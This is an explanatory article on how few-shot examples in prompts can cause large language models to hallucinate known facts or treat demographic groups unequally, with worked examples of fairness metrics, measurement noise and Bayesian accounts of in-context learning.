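# How few-shot examples cause hallucination and demographic bias in large language models

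## Few-shot examples, factual recall and group bias

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, a few worked examples and then a new input to complete in the same form. Each example pairs an input with its answer. Researchers also call the examples demonstrations, exemplars or shots. The method takes little effort and often raises accuracy, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends it as one of the most reliable ways to steer a model's output. It also advises users to vary their examples so that the model does not pick up unintended patterns. Some of these patterns cause a model to give false answers to questions it otherwise gets right, and others change how it treats men and women, or Black and White job applicants.

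### The parts of a few-shot prompt

Take an employer who uses a model to screen applications for a post that requires a degree from a German university. The prompt might read:

```
Does the applicant hold a degree from a German university? Answer Yes or No.

Applicant: Anna Keller, BSc, Heidelberg University. Qualifies: Yes
Applicant: Mark Dawson, BSc, University of Vienna. Qualifies: No
Applicant: Laura Brooks, BSc, Leipzig University. Qualifies:
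```

The first line is the instruction. The lines about Keller and Dawson are the examples, and the unfinished line about Brooks is the test question. Without the two examples, this would be a zero-shot prompt, and with only one, it would be a one-shot prompt.

These terms became common after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Brown and colleagues typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that GPT-3 had to answer without any source text, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The model adapted to the task from the prompt alone, without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the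 prompt.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or only recognises one from its training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also notes that in-context learning, despite its name, need not involve learning anything new. If examples only point to a familiar task, a wrong answer among them may do little damage, but a model that learns from them will learn the mistake too.

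An example shows the model how to answer, while a retrieved document, the other common addition to a prompt, supplies content for the answer. In Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, a prompt asks for a phone's specifications as structured data, and the added examples describe other products to show that the field names should be in lower case. In the screening prompt, a list of German universities would be a document. If the list wrongly left out Leipzig, a model that rejected Brooks would be following its source. An example with a wrong answer about Vienna contains no information about Leipzig, so if it makes the model reject Brooks, it must do so in some way other than supplying a false fact about her university.

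### Two kinds of hallucination

The screening prompt doesn't give the location of Leipzig, so the model has to answer from knowledge stored in its weights, which is called factual recall. When recall fails and the model gives a false answer, the error is usually called a hallucination, but the term also covers other errors. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict or invent facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction or a supplied text, or contradict themselves. Bad examples can make answers less factual even when the prompt supplies no source text.

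A model can answer a factual question wrongly because it lacks the fact or despite having it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, built a test to distinguish the two cases. They put each question to a model six times under a neutral prompt, once taking its most probable answer and five times sampling with some randomness. If the correct answer never appeared, they counted the fact as missing. If it appeared only some of the time, they excluded the question. If it appeared all six times, they counted the model as having the fact and asked again under an altered prompt, where they classed a wrong answer as a hallucination despite knowledge. One of the altered prompts places three false question-and-answer pairs before the test question, such as a pair that gives helium as the element with the symbol H. The neutral prompt had three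 correct examples, so the test compares false examples with correct ones rather than with no examples.

The separation matters because few-shot examples do not change the model's weights, so they cannot delete a fact. They can harm factual recall only on questions the model could already answer. A plain error rate combines these errors with errors on questions the model could not answer even without the examples.

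Even strong models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models could not produce directly. The study used no bad examples, so it doesn't measure the damage they do, but its results suggest that frontier models' errors on facts of this sort are now mostly failures to recall what they have encoded. A prompt might plausibly cause or fix such failures.

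Researchers still disagree about which errors count as hallucinations and how to test whether a model knew the right answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would reserve the word hallucination for confident errors and exclude answers that admit uncertainty; only 35% of the papers they audited did so. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under any rewording, change of instruction or sampling setting, and a confabulation if it never does. This is a much laxer test of knowledge than that of Simhi and colleagues, since a single success is enough. A Gemma model answered the median semantic-illusion question correctly on only 17% of rewordings, and a Llama model on 13%. On a yes-or-no question like the one about Brooks, a lucky guess would pass. *HACK* (2025) keeps the stricter approach, counting a failure under an equivalent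 prompt only if the model first answers correctly and consistently under direct prompts. The stricter test seems better for studying few-shot examples, because a model that gets a question right one time in six will often get it wrong under bad examples by chance alone.

### Group disparity and its two sources

A group disparity is a difference between demographic groups in a model's outputs or in its error rates, and these two measures can disagree. Suppose that a model screens applicants for German degrees, which 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women hold, and makes no mistakes. Its pass rate is 20 points higher for men, a large disparity, but there is no disparity in recall, the share of true cases that the model labels correctly, because it finds every qualified applicant in both groups. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse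 and colleagues, 2023) measures disparity by comparing recall between groups.

Neither figure shows what causes a difference. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes arising from historical and structural asymmetries of power. A gap caused by a chance choice of unusual examples may be a group disparity without being a social bias in that sense, but it harms the disadvantaged applicant just as much.

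Some demographic disparities appear even without few-shot examples. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to screen fictitious applicants with a zero-shot prompt, which contains no examples. The applicants came in 24,024 pairs, identical except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. The models released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training (the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour) explain the reversal. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model tested from before 2024.

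Bias from the prompt changes with the examples, even when the model stays the same. In practice it adds to the bias left by training. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave four models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected the choice of occupation. The pattern of bias across 40 occupations under few-shot prompts correlated at 0.94 or more with the pattern in the models' plain next-word predictions. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or more when the researchers varied the number of examples, their stereotyped content and their balance. This is good evidence that bias from training survives prompting, but weaker evidence that examples are harmless, because the correlation measures the pattern of bias and not its size. A set of examples that halved or doubled the bias for every occupation would leave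 the correlation unchanged, and some sets in the study did reduce the bias.

### Four faults in a set of examples

A set of examples can go wrong in at least four ways. The table shows each one using a version of the screening prompt extended to eight examples.

| Fault | Instance among the eight examples |
|---|---|
| False answers | The applicant from the University of Vienna gets a Yes. |
| Skewed label frequencies | Seven applicants get a No and one gets a Yes, all correctly, although half of the real applicants qualify. |
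| Skewed group frequencies | Seven applicants are men and one is a woman, although half of the real applicants are women. |
| Skewed link between group and label | The four men all hold German degrees and get a Yes; the four women all hold foreign degrees and get a No. |

Checking each example against the facts would reveal only the false answers, because every answer in the other three rows is right. The skewed link is the hardest to notice because counting doesn't reveal it either. There are four men and four women, and four Yeses and four Noes, so the problem is entirely in how the answers are paired with gender. None of this requires ill will. A recruiter who pastes in the last eight decisions will carry over any skew in them, and according to Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering*, recent models are very sensitive to the details of examples.

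Two of these faults are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Whether a set of examples is skewed depends on the baseline. If only one real applicant in ten qualifies, a prompt with four Yeses and four Noes misstates the odds, and it is debatable whether equal numbers or true proportions should count as neutral. A false answer can also serve as a hint about the task. A model that sees a Yes for Vienna might treat the requirement as a degree from a German-speaking country. Its later answers would then be wrong by the employer's standard but consistent with the example.

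### How researchers first described label bias

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew attention to the effect of label frequencies while investigating why GPT-3's accuracy varied so widely from one prompt to the next. In one experiment, the smallest version they used, with 2.7 billion weights, classified film reviews as positive or negative after seeing four examples. Reordering the examples could move its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

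Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. Majority-label bias makes the model favour the label that is most frequent among the examples. Recency bias makes it repeat the labels that come last, and this can outweigh frequency. When the prompt gave three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative. Common-token bias comes from training rather than the prompt, and makes the model favour words that were frequent in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted articles into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

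The same experiments also tested factual recall by giving the 2.7-billion-weight model four completed facts and a new one to complete. The model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, when it should have done so 24.7% of the time. It repeated answers from the last two examples more often than those from the first two. People use examples to show a model how to answer and documents to supply the content, but the model may take content from the examples too.

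Zhao and colleagues also found that these biases mostly shift a model's probabilities in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, but raising the cut-off for a positive label from 50% to 68% would have made it right 94% of the time. The model still had the information needed to answer correctly, much as it does in a hallucination despite knowledge. Their remedy, calibration, corrects for the shift.

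Newer models still show majority-label bias, though unevenly. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) repeats the four-example sentiment test on a family of open models. The larger models and the instruction-tuned ones (those trained further to follow instructions) depended less on the majority label. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues found the bias in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on medical images. They also found group majority-label bias, a version that operates within demographic groups.

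The extreme case is a prompt in which every example has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight such examples and tested them on items from the missing class. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% with balanced labels. For the largest model, with 8 billion weights, giving just one of the eight examples a different label raised accuracy from zero to 42%. Size did not protect the models, which seems to conflict with the Salamandra result, but all six were base models without instruction tuning.

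The bias is also not always equally strong in both directions. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used a Llama model with 8 billion weights to judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. On one of their two datasets, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted 86.0% when given three Yes examples and one No, and 58.0%, close to the human rate, when given one Yes and three Noes. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards Yes, so a skew towards No had to cancel that lean first. They had only one set of examples with the Yes skew, and it also contained a different mix of question types, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

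## How the effect of examples is measured

To measure how examples affect a model's answers, researchers change the examples, keep the rest of the prompt the same and compare the answers. They need to quantify the harm, for example as a gap between two demographic groups or a count of false answers. They also need to know how much that number varies when the examples stay the same, because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

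### Formulas for group disparity

The common measures of disparity use a screening model's pass rate, its recall (also called the true-positive rate) and its false-positive rate, which is the share of unqualified applicants that it passes. For two groups:

```
Statistical parity difference = pass rate (group 1) - pass rate (group 2)
Recall gap                    = recall (group 1) - recall (group 2)
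False-positive gap            = false-positive rate (group 1) - false-positive rate (group 2)
Equalized odds difference     = the larger of |recall gap| and |false-positive gap|,
                                or else the average of the two
```

In an invented example, two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified. The model passes 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from group 1, and 30 qualified and 5 unqualified applicants from group 2.

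| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 35/100 = 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recall | 40/50 = 0.80 | 30/50 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 10/50 = 0.20 | 5/50 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

The equalized odds difference is 0.20 when defined as the larger gap and 0.15 when defined as the average. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (Hu, Liu and Du, 2024) uses the larger gap, while *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses the average. With these gaps, the same model would look a quarter less biased in the second paper. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, can calculate either version and defaults to the larger gap. The names of the measures also vary. Statistical parity is also called demographic parity, and Recasens and colleagues call the absolute recall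 gap equal opportunity.

Metrics also differ in how they treat signs. Recasens and colleagues subtract the privileged group's pass rate from the other group's, so their statistical parity difference is −0.15 if group 1 is privileged. IBM has used an average odds difference that averages the signed gaps in false-positive rate and recall, so gaps with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the model passed 20 unqualified applicants from group 2 instead of 5. The false-positive gap would be −0.20, the recall gap would still be +0.20, and their average would be zero. The statistical parity difference would also be zero, because 50 applicants would pass in each group. Yet the model would still reject qualified applicants from group 2 twice as often as those from group 1. When Fairlearn's developers discussed their own formula on GitHub, one participant was "very surprised" that another toolkit would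 allow such cancelling.

With more than two groups, researchers have to choose which gap to report. Aguirre and colleagues subtract the largest recall difference between any two groups from 1, so a model with equal recall for every group scores 1 and the invented case scores 0.80. A perfect score doesn't show that a model classifies well, because a model that gives everyone the same answer also scores 1. In one of their settings, UL2 had a perfect score but classified worse than random guessing, and they excluded such results.

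Their test of whether a gap is real is less convincing. They resampled each group's results 100 times and checked whether the resampled recall scores came from the same distribution. But a group's resampled scores cluster around the recall first observed, which is itself partly due to chance. With 100 resamples, the test will flag most accidental differences along with the real ones.

### Counting new errors on known facts

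To measure the effect on factual recall, researchers first select questions the model can already answer, for instance with the six-out-of-six test of Simhi and colleagues. They then change only the examples, ideally by only switching their answers from true to false, so that the instruction, the test question, the number of examples and the example questions stay the same. Each wrong answer to a known question counts as a new error.

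Some of those errors would have occurred anyway. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing six independent attempts, and it can then fail the seventh even though nothing has changed. New wording also changes some answers even when it contains nothing false. When Simhi and colleagues used an error-free prompt that told the models to be factual, the models still missed 4–12% of the questions they had just passed.

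Measuring how many errors false examples cause requires a comparison group, in which the model gets the same questions, whose answers it knows, with a new set of correct examples. Suppose the model knows 1,000 facts but misses 60 of them with the new correct examples and 160 with false ones. The false examples account for 100 of the 160 errors, which adds 10 percentage points to the error rate.

Scoring can also introduce errors. Simhi and colleagues let the model write only five tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for an exact match with the correct answer. This method is quick and reproducible, but if a new set of examples prompts the model to answer in full sentences, the correct answer may come after the fifth token and not be counted.

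The strict entry test also leaves out questions that the model gets right four or five times out of six, which are probably the easiest for bad examples to make the model get wrong. The design measures only damage to firm knowledge, so the total damage in ordinary use may be larger.

### The Turing Institute's procedure

The Alan Turing Institute's *Few-Shot Fairness Evaluation* describes how to measure group disparity by systematically varying the demographic characteristics in the examples and recording how the outputs for different groups change. The evaluation covers prompt sensitivity (how the choice of examples affects fairness), stereotype amplification (whether biased examples have a disproportionate effect) and consistency (whether similar inputs are treated equitably whatever the examples).

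An employer could apply this to the screening prompt by running the same test applicants through three versions of it, with different examples: four men and four women, seven men and one woman, and one man and seven women. How much the gap between men and women changes across versions would show the prompt's sensitivity. Comparing the skew in the answers with the skew in the examples would show whether the model amplifies it. To test consistency, the employer could enter pairs of applicants who differ only in name and check whether the model treats both the same under every version.

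The Institute gives no sample sizes, formulas or pass marks, so two evaluators could follow the procedure and reach different verdicts. The one research paper it lists, *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is of limited help because it defines fairness as even treatment of labels, not of people. Ma, Zhang and colleagues give the model a meaningless input such as "[N/A]" after the examples, and call the prompt fairer the more evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels. A prompt could score perfectly on this measure and still lead the model to treat men and women differently.

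The first of the seven limits that the Institute lists is that there are too many possible sets of examples to test them all. With N candidate examples, the number of ordered sets of every size is the sum of N!/(N − k)! for k from 1 to N. For eight candidate examples the total is 109,600, although Ma and colleagues put it at over a million. A recruiter who picks eight examples from 100 past decisions has about 7.5 quadrillion ordered sets to choose from. Evaluators therefore have to test a sample, which can easily miss a rare bad set. If one set in 20 produces a large gap, a random sample of 20 sets will miss all such sets 36% of the time.

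The remaining limits are more practical. Small differences in wording or format may change the result, and a result may not hold for another prompt template. More varied examples may reduce accuracy. The evaluator needs test data with demographic labels, which may be missing, expensive or sensitive. The evaluator also needs expert knowledge of which examples people would realistically choose. Testing more groups and more sets of examples takes more computation.

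The warning about templates has some support. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a Qwen model write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four kinds of text, and counted stereotyped keywords. With a 5% cut-off, the model failed for all four groups when it continued a story and passed for all four when it wrote a personnel memo. The kind of text changed the overall level of stereotyping, but the gaps between groups, pooled over all four kinds, were six points or less. The audit is therefore weaker evidence that templates change the disparity between groups.

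### How noise passes for bias

Even with one fixed prompt, the gap measured in a finite test is partly due to chance. In the invented case, each recall figure is based on 50 applicants, and the 20-point recall gap has a 95% margin of error of about 17.5 points either way. The 10-point false-positive gap has a margin of about 14 points, so the true gap could be zero.

Summaries that ignore direction turn this luck into apparent bias, because chance gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed by proof and simulation that the usual summaries, such as the range between groups or the average deviation from the mean, overstate disparity. For the variance between groups the error has a simple form:

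```
expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group scores
```

Even a model that treats every group identically will show some measured disparity, and more when the groups are smaller. On a real dataset of incomes, Lum and colleagues found significant disparities with uncorrected measures, but these disappeared when they corrected for this effect.

To check whether a gap exceeds random variation, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, treat the difference between the runs as the noise floor, and look for larger gaps. But the noise floor and the gap must be calculated with the same statistic. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) learned this from a mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They gave models invented hiring, lending and medical triage cases, each under six kinds of name (male and female names associated with White, Black and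 Hispanic people). They then divided the range of the six scores, highest minus lowest, by the difference between two runs, and first interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity.

However, six draws have a larger range on average than two, even if they come from the same distribution. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected difference between two draws is 1.128σ and the expected range of six is 2.534σ. If the names have no effect, the expected range across six groups is still about 2.25 times the expected difference between two runs. The ratio is 1.5 for three groups and 2.73 for ten. The right comparison for the range across six groups is the range of six draws of the noise seen in repeated runs.

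This correction removed most of the apparent bias. Morla and colleagues had 40 sets of results, some of them overlapping. In the mismatched comparison, 32 were above the noise floor, but only 10 were in the corrected one. The researchers attribute the remaining 10 to near-deterministic behaviour. A model that gives almost the same score every time has a noise floor near zero, which makes any ratio to it unreliable.

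Measuring only the spread can also miss a small, consistent effect. Morla and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, in which they shuffled the group labels within each case 10,000 times to see how often chance put the group averages as far apart as the real ones. Of 34 results, four remained significant after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring, and in each, White male names scored lowest, 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100 below the highest group. None of these four had a spread above the noise floor. Two other results did, by a statistically clear margin, but they showed no consistent order among the groups, so an audit using only one method would have missed some of these results.

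The study varied names rather than few-shot examples, but the arithmetic and the warning about small samples apply to any comparison of several groups. With 24 cases and two runs of each, the shuffling test would detect an effect of half a noise standard deviation only 66% of the time. Morla and colleagues recommend at least 36 cases and three runs. Repeats are necessary even when a model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) is set to zero. At that setting, a model on their own machine gave two different decisions in response to three identical requests.

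Large effects are easy to distinguish from such noise. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran every baseline prompt twice on three benchmarks, and the models' choice rates differed between runs by an average of 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Adding a short cue in favour of one option, in some cases a set of three examples, changed the rates by 12 to 18 points.

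Rerunning a prompt measures the randomness in a model's answers but not the variation from the choice of examples. Two sets of examples with different numbers of women will also differ in the applicants' jobs, the phrasing and other details. To attribute a gap in results to the number of women, a researcher has to show that it is larger than the usual difference in results between two sets with the same number of women.

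Measured bias can also vary with the random seed used in training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech models that differed only in their training seed gave conflicting results on group disparity. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the spread across the six models was 2.7 times as wide as the uncertainty interval from a single run. Testing with only one set of few-shot examples may likewise make results look more precise than they are.

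The baseline prompt should usually contain examples too, because even neutral examples lengthen a prompt and change its format, which can shift the answers. Recasens and colleagues, who had models generate artificial records of people, first had each model write records without any examples. They used those records as neutral examples in the baseline prompt, then skewed a chosen share of them, called the bias fraction π. A difference from this baseline reflects the skew rather than the presence of examples. A zero-shot baseline is still useful for deciding whether to include examples at all.

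### Maxima over random seeds

Some studies repeat a test with several random seeds, which determine the examples drawn, and report the largest gap. The largest gap tends to grow with the number of draws and the variance of the gaps. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected largest gap in n draws is μ + cσ, where c depends only on n. A University of Washington table gives c as 1.163 for 5 draws and 1.867 for 20.

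Suppose the gap averages 10 points under both few-shot and zero-shot prompts. The standard deviation across seeds (σ) is 3 points for few-shot prompts, because each seed brings new examples, and 0.5 points for zero-shot prompts, because the prompt never changes. Over five seeds, the expected maximum gap is 13.5 points for few-shot and 10.6 for zero-shot. With 20 seeds, the few-shot expected maximum rises to 15.6. Comparing these maximums makes few-shot prompting seem to add three to five points of bias, although the average gap is the same.

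Using equal numbers of seeds would remove only part of the problem, because the variances still differ. An employer can get some idea from the maximum of how badly an unlucky choice of examples could turn out, but it should be reported with the mean, the standard deviation and the number of draws. A separate problem is that Hu and colleagues compare few-shot averages over five seeds with a single zero-shot result, so the zero-shot noise is unknown.

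Choosing the best of many results can give the appearance of improvement where there is none. To address this in language research, *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed reporting the best result expected for a given computing budget. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured the problem for group disparity by comparing 36 alternative prompts for detecting toxic comments with an original prompt. They scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group it served worst. The best alternative beat the original by 1.9 percentage points, which is less than the 2.7 points expected by chance if none of the 36 were better than the original.

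Scoring by the worst group can also understate a gain. In a test across six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, which initially had the lowest accuracy, by 6.1 points. The worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German now had the lowest accuracy. Marchenko and Somov therefore also track the group that was worst at the start.

### What a sound test reports

A sound test of few-shot examples includes results for several sets drawn by a stated rule, and for several orders of each set, since reordering alone can change a model's accuracy a lot. It repeats the baseline often enough to estimate how much results vary by chance, and gives an uncertainty interval for each gap. Vladimirova and colleagues also ask for the exact prompts, the decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words), the random seeds, the number of samples, and refusals broken down by group.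 Many audits discard refusals as missing data, which hides any difference in how often a model refuses to help each group.

When a model chooses between two options, each should appear first half the time, so that a preference for the first option isn't mistaken for a preference for a group. Blandfort and colleagues do this. They also test matched cues in favour of each group and record the direction of each shift as well as its size, because size alone would hide cases in which a cue in favour of one group moves the model towards the other.

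The average absolute gap measures how large the gaps are regardless of direction, while the average signed gap measures whether the example sets favour one group overall. Suppose four sets give gaps of +8, −8, +6 and −6 points, where a plus sign favours men. The average absolute gap is 7 points, but the average signed gap is zero. The sets do not favour men or women overall, but an applicant's chances depend heavily on which set the employer used. If all four gaps were positive, both averages would be 7 points, and the employer should look for a cause the sets share or a bias the model already had.

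## Why examples change answers: theory and evidence from inside models

One explanation for how a false example about Vienna could change a model's answer about Leipzig is that models are trained to predict the next piece of text. To do this, a model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing, and the examples in the prompt are evidence. A run of false answers makes it more likely that the text comes from someone who gets things wrong, so the most plausible continuation is another wrong answer.

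### Examples as evidence

Xie and three co-workers turned this idea into a theory. In Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs which words tend to follow which. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far, and a few-shot prompt draws on the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likeliest concept is one that pairs names with nationalities, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

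```
p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

The second factor follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. It is proportional to how common the concept was in training (the prior) multiplied by how probable the prompt is given that concept (the likelihood).

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough examples make the model's prediction as good as it can be. The examples must favour the right concept over its rivals strongly enough to outweigh the confusion caused by unnatural jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which are rare in biographies. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the right concept occurred in that text. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial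 text with five concepts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept that was missing from training.

A concept can also be a kind of speaker. In a toy case with two kinds, accurate and inaccurate, the probability that the speaker is inaccurate is 0.01 before any examples. An inaccurate speaker gives a false answer with probability 0.9, and an accurate one with probability 0.05.

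```
Prior odds of an inaccurate speaker         0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99
Effect of each false example on the odds    × 0.9 / 0.05 = × 18
Odds after three false examples             18³ / 99 = 58.9
Probability of an inaccurate speaker        58.9 / 59.9 = 0.98
```

One false example raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.15, two raise it to 0.77, and three raise it to 0.98. Over the same three examples, the chance that the next answer is false rises from 0.06 to 0.89.

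This is too strong, partly because it treats the three errors as independent. They may all come from one bad source, in which case the second and third add little evidence. If three examples counted as only √3, or about 1.7, the probability of an inaccurate speaker would be 0.60. The toy case also allows only two kinds of speaker. Adding a third kind, who has a prior of 0.1 and is wrong half the time, lowers the chance of a false next answer from 0.89 to 0.64. An accurate speaker will also make more mistakes on hard questions. If that speaker's error rate is 0.3 instead of 0.05, three false answers raise the probability of an inaccurate speaker only to 0.21. So if the account is right, false answers to easy questions should do more damage than false answers to obscure ones, which a model may not recognize as false.

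### How well the Bayesian account fits

The best support for the idea of a speaker comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights up to 128 examples in which someone says whether they would make a certain statement. The answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist, that the model would not normally adopt. As examples accumulated, the probability of an answer in character rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve with a formula in which evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, as in the toy case, but with diminishing returns:

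```
log odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^s,   with s below 1
```

Here N is the number of examples and b is the model's initial leaning. The term a × m represents steering, where the researchers add a vector of strength m to the model's internal state to push it towards the persona. In the theory, steering changes the prior, so it should shift the whole curve and change how many examples the model needs. It did, and the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. This shift is stronger evidence for the theory than the S-shaped curve, which many theories could produce, especially with four adjustable numbers.

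Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues also found that a Bayesian formula describes how accuracy changes with the number of examples (*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, 2024). The formula fitted results from GPT-2 models as well as existing formulas did. It also predicted when examples would bring back behaviour that post-training had suppressed in instruction-tuned models.

Stricter tests go against the theory that in-context learning is Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed models a series of coin flips and had them generate more. Flips that a model makes up contain no new information, so on average they should not change its later predictions. After 50 real flips, most models passed this test when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but their predictions often drifted when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5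 clearly failed. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* concludes that it is not. The results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they may matter less for few-shot prompts, which usually ask for one short answer, because the models did best over short stretches.

The order of examples is a bigger problem in practice. Order should not affect a model that treats the examples as independent evidence, but Zhao and colleagues found that reordering them could move a model's performance from barely above chance to good. Even the scores of the small networks Xie and colleagues studied varied by 10 to 40 points across orderings of the same four examples.

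Reasoning may narrow the gap between models' answers and Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, had five open models revise their probabilities while they guessed an animal from yes-or-no questions or classified invented proteins from measurements. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right answer was at least 30 points below the exact Bayesian result. Letting three of the models reason before answering brought them close to the exact result on the simpler protein task. However, those prompts contained all the numbers needed and an instruction to calculate, and few-shot prompts contain neither. Bayes' rule is best treated as a rough guide to how examples shift answers, not as a procedure that models carry out by default.

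Large models show traces of something similar internally. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), internal states shifted smoothly as the prompt supplied more evidence, and their position tracked how uncertain an exact Bayesian reasoner would be. The paper does not claim that the models compute true Bayesian probabilities for ordinary language.

### A mixture of old habits and new examples

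A false answer bears on whether the speaker is reliable. A skew in the number of men and women bears on a proportion, and here the effect of examples should be more gradual. Recasens and colleagues describe it with a mixture:

```
output distribution ≈ (1 − α) × zero-shot distribution
                      + α × transform(example distribution)
```

The zero-shot distribution is what the model produces from the same prompt template without examples. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the overall strength of the examples. The transform represents how a particular model changes the proportions it imitates.

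Suppose a model is writing artificial applicant records. Without examples, 10% of its applicants are women. If 60% of the applicants in the examples are women, α is 0.7, and the transform leaves proportions unchanged, then the output will contain 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45% women. Each ten-point increase in the share of women in the examples raises their share in the output by seven points.

Recasens and colleagues took the idea from the Bayesian account, and the two agree exactly for a proportion under the usual beta prior. If the prior counts for as much as s examples, the weight α after k examples is k/(k + s). With s = 30, α would be 0.4 after 20 examples and 0.7 after 70. The theory therefore predicts a sudden jump when the model is choosing between two kinds of speaker, but a straight line when it is estimating a share. In Recasens and colleagues' experiments on artificial records,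 the effect of skewed examples was close to linear.

The formula's weak point is the transform. If the output contained 50% women instead of 45%, α might be 0.8, or it might still be 0.7 while the transform raises the share of women in the examples from 60% to 67%. One measurement can't distinguish between these explanations. With no restriction on the transform, the formula would fit almost any result, so it is more useful for organising measurements than for explaining them.

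### Recognising a task or learning from the labels

Both calculations assume that the answers in the examples matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, cast doubt on this by giving models examples with random labels. They tested six models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than five points relative to correct labels. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

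Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show a model the possible answers, the kind of input and the format, and that the model then recognises a task it has already learned. This fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the inputs are also evidence about the concept.

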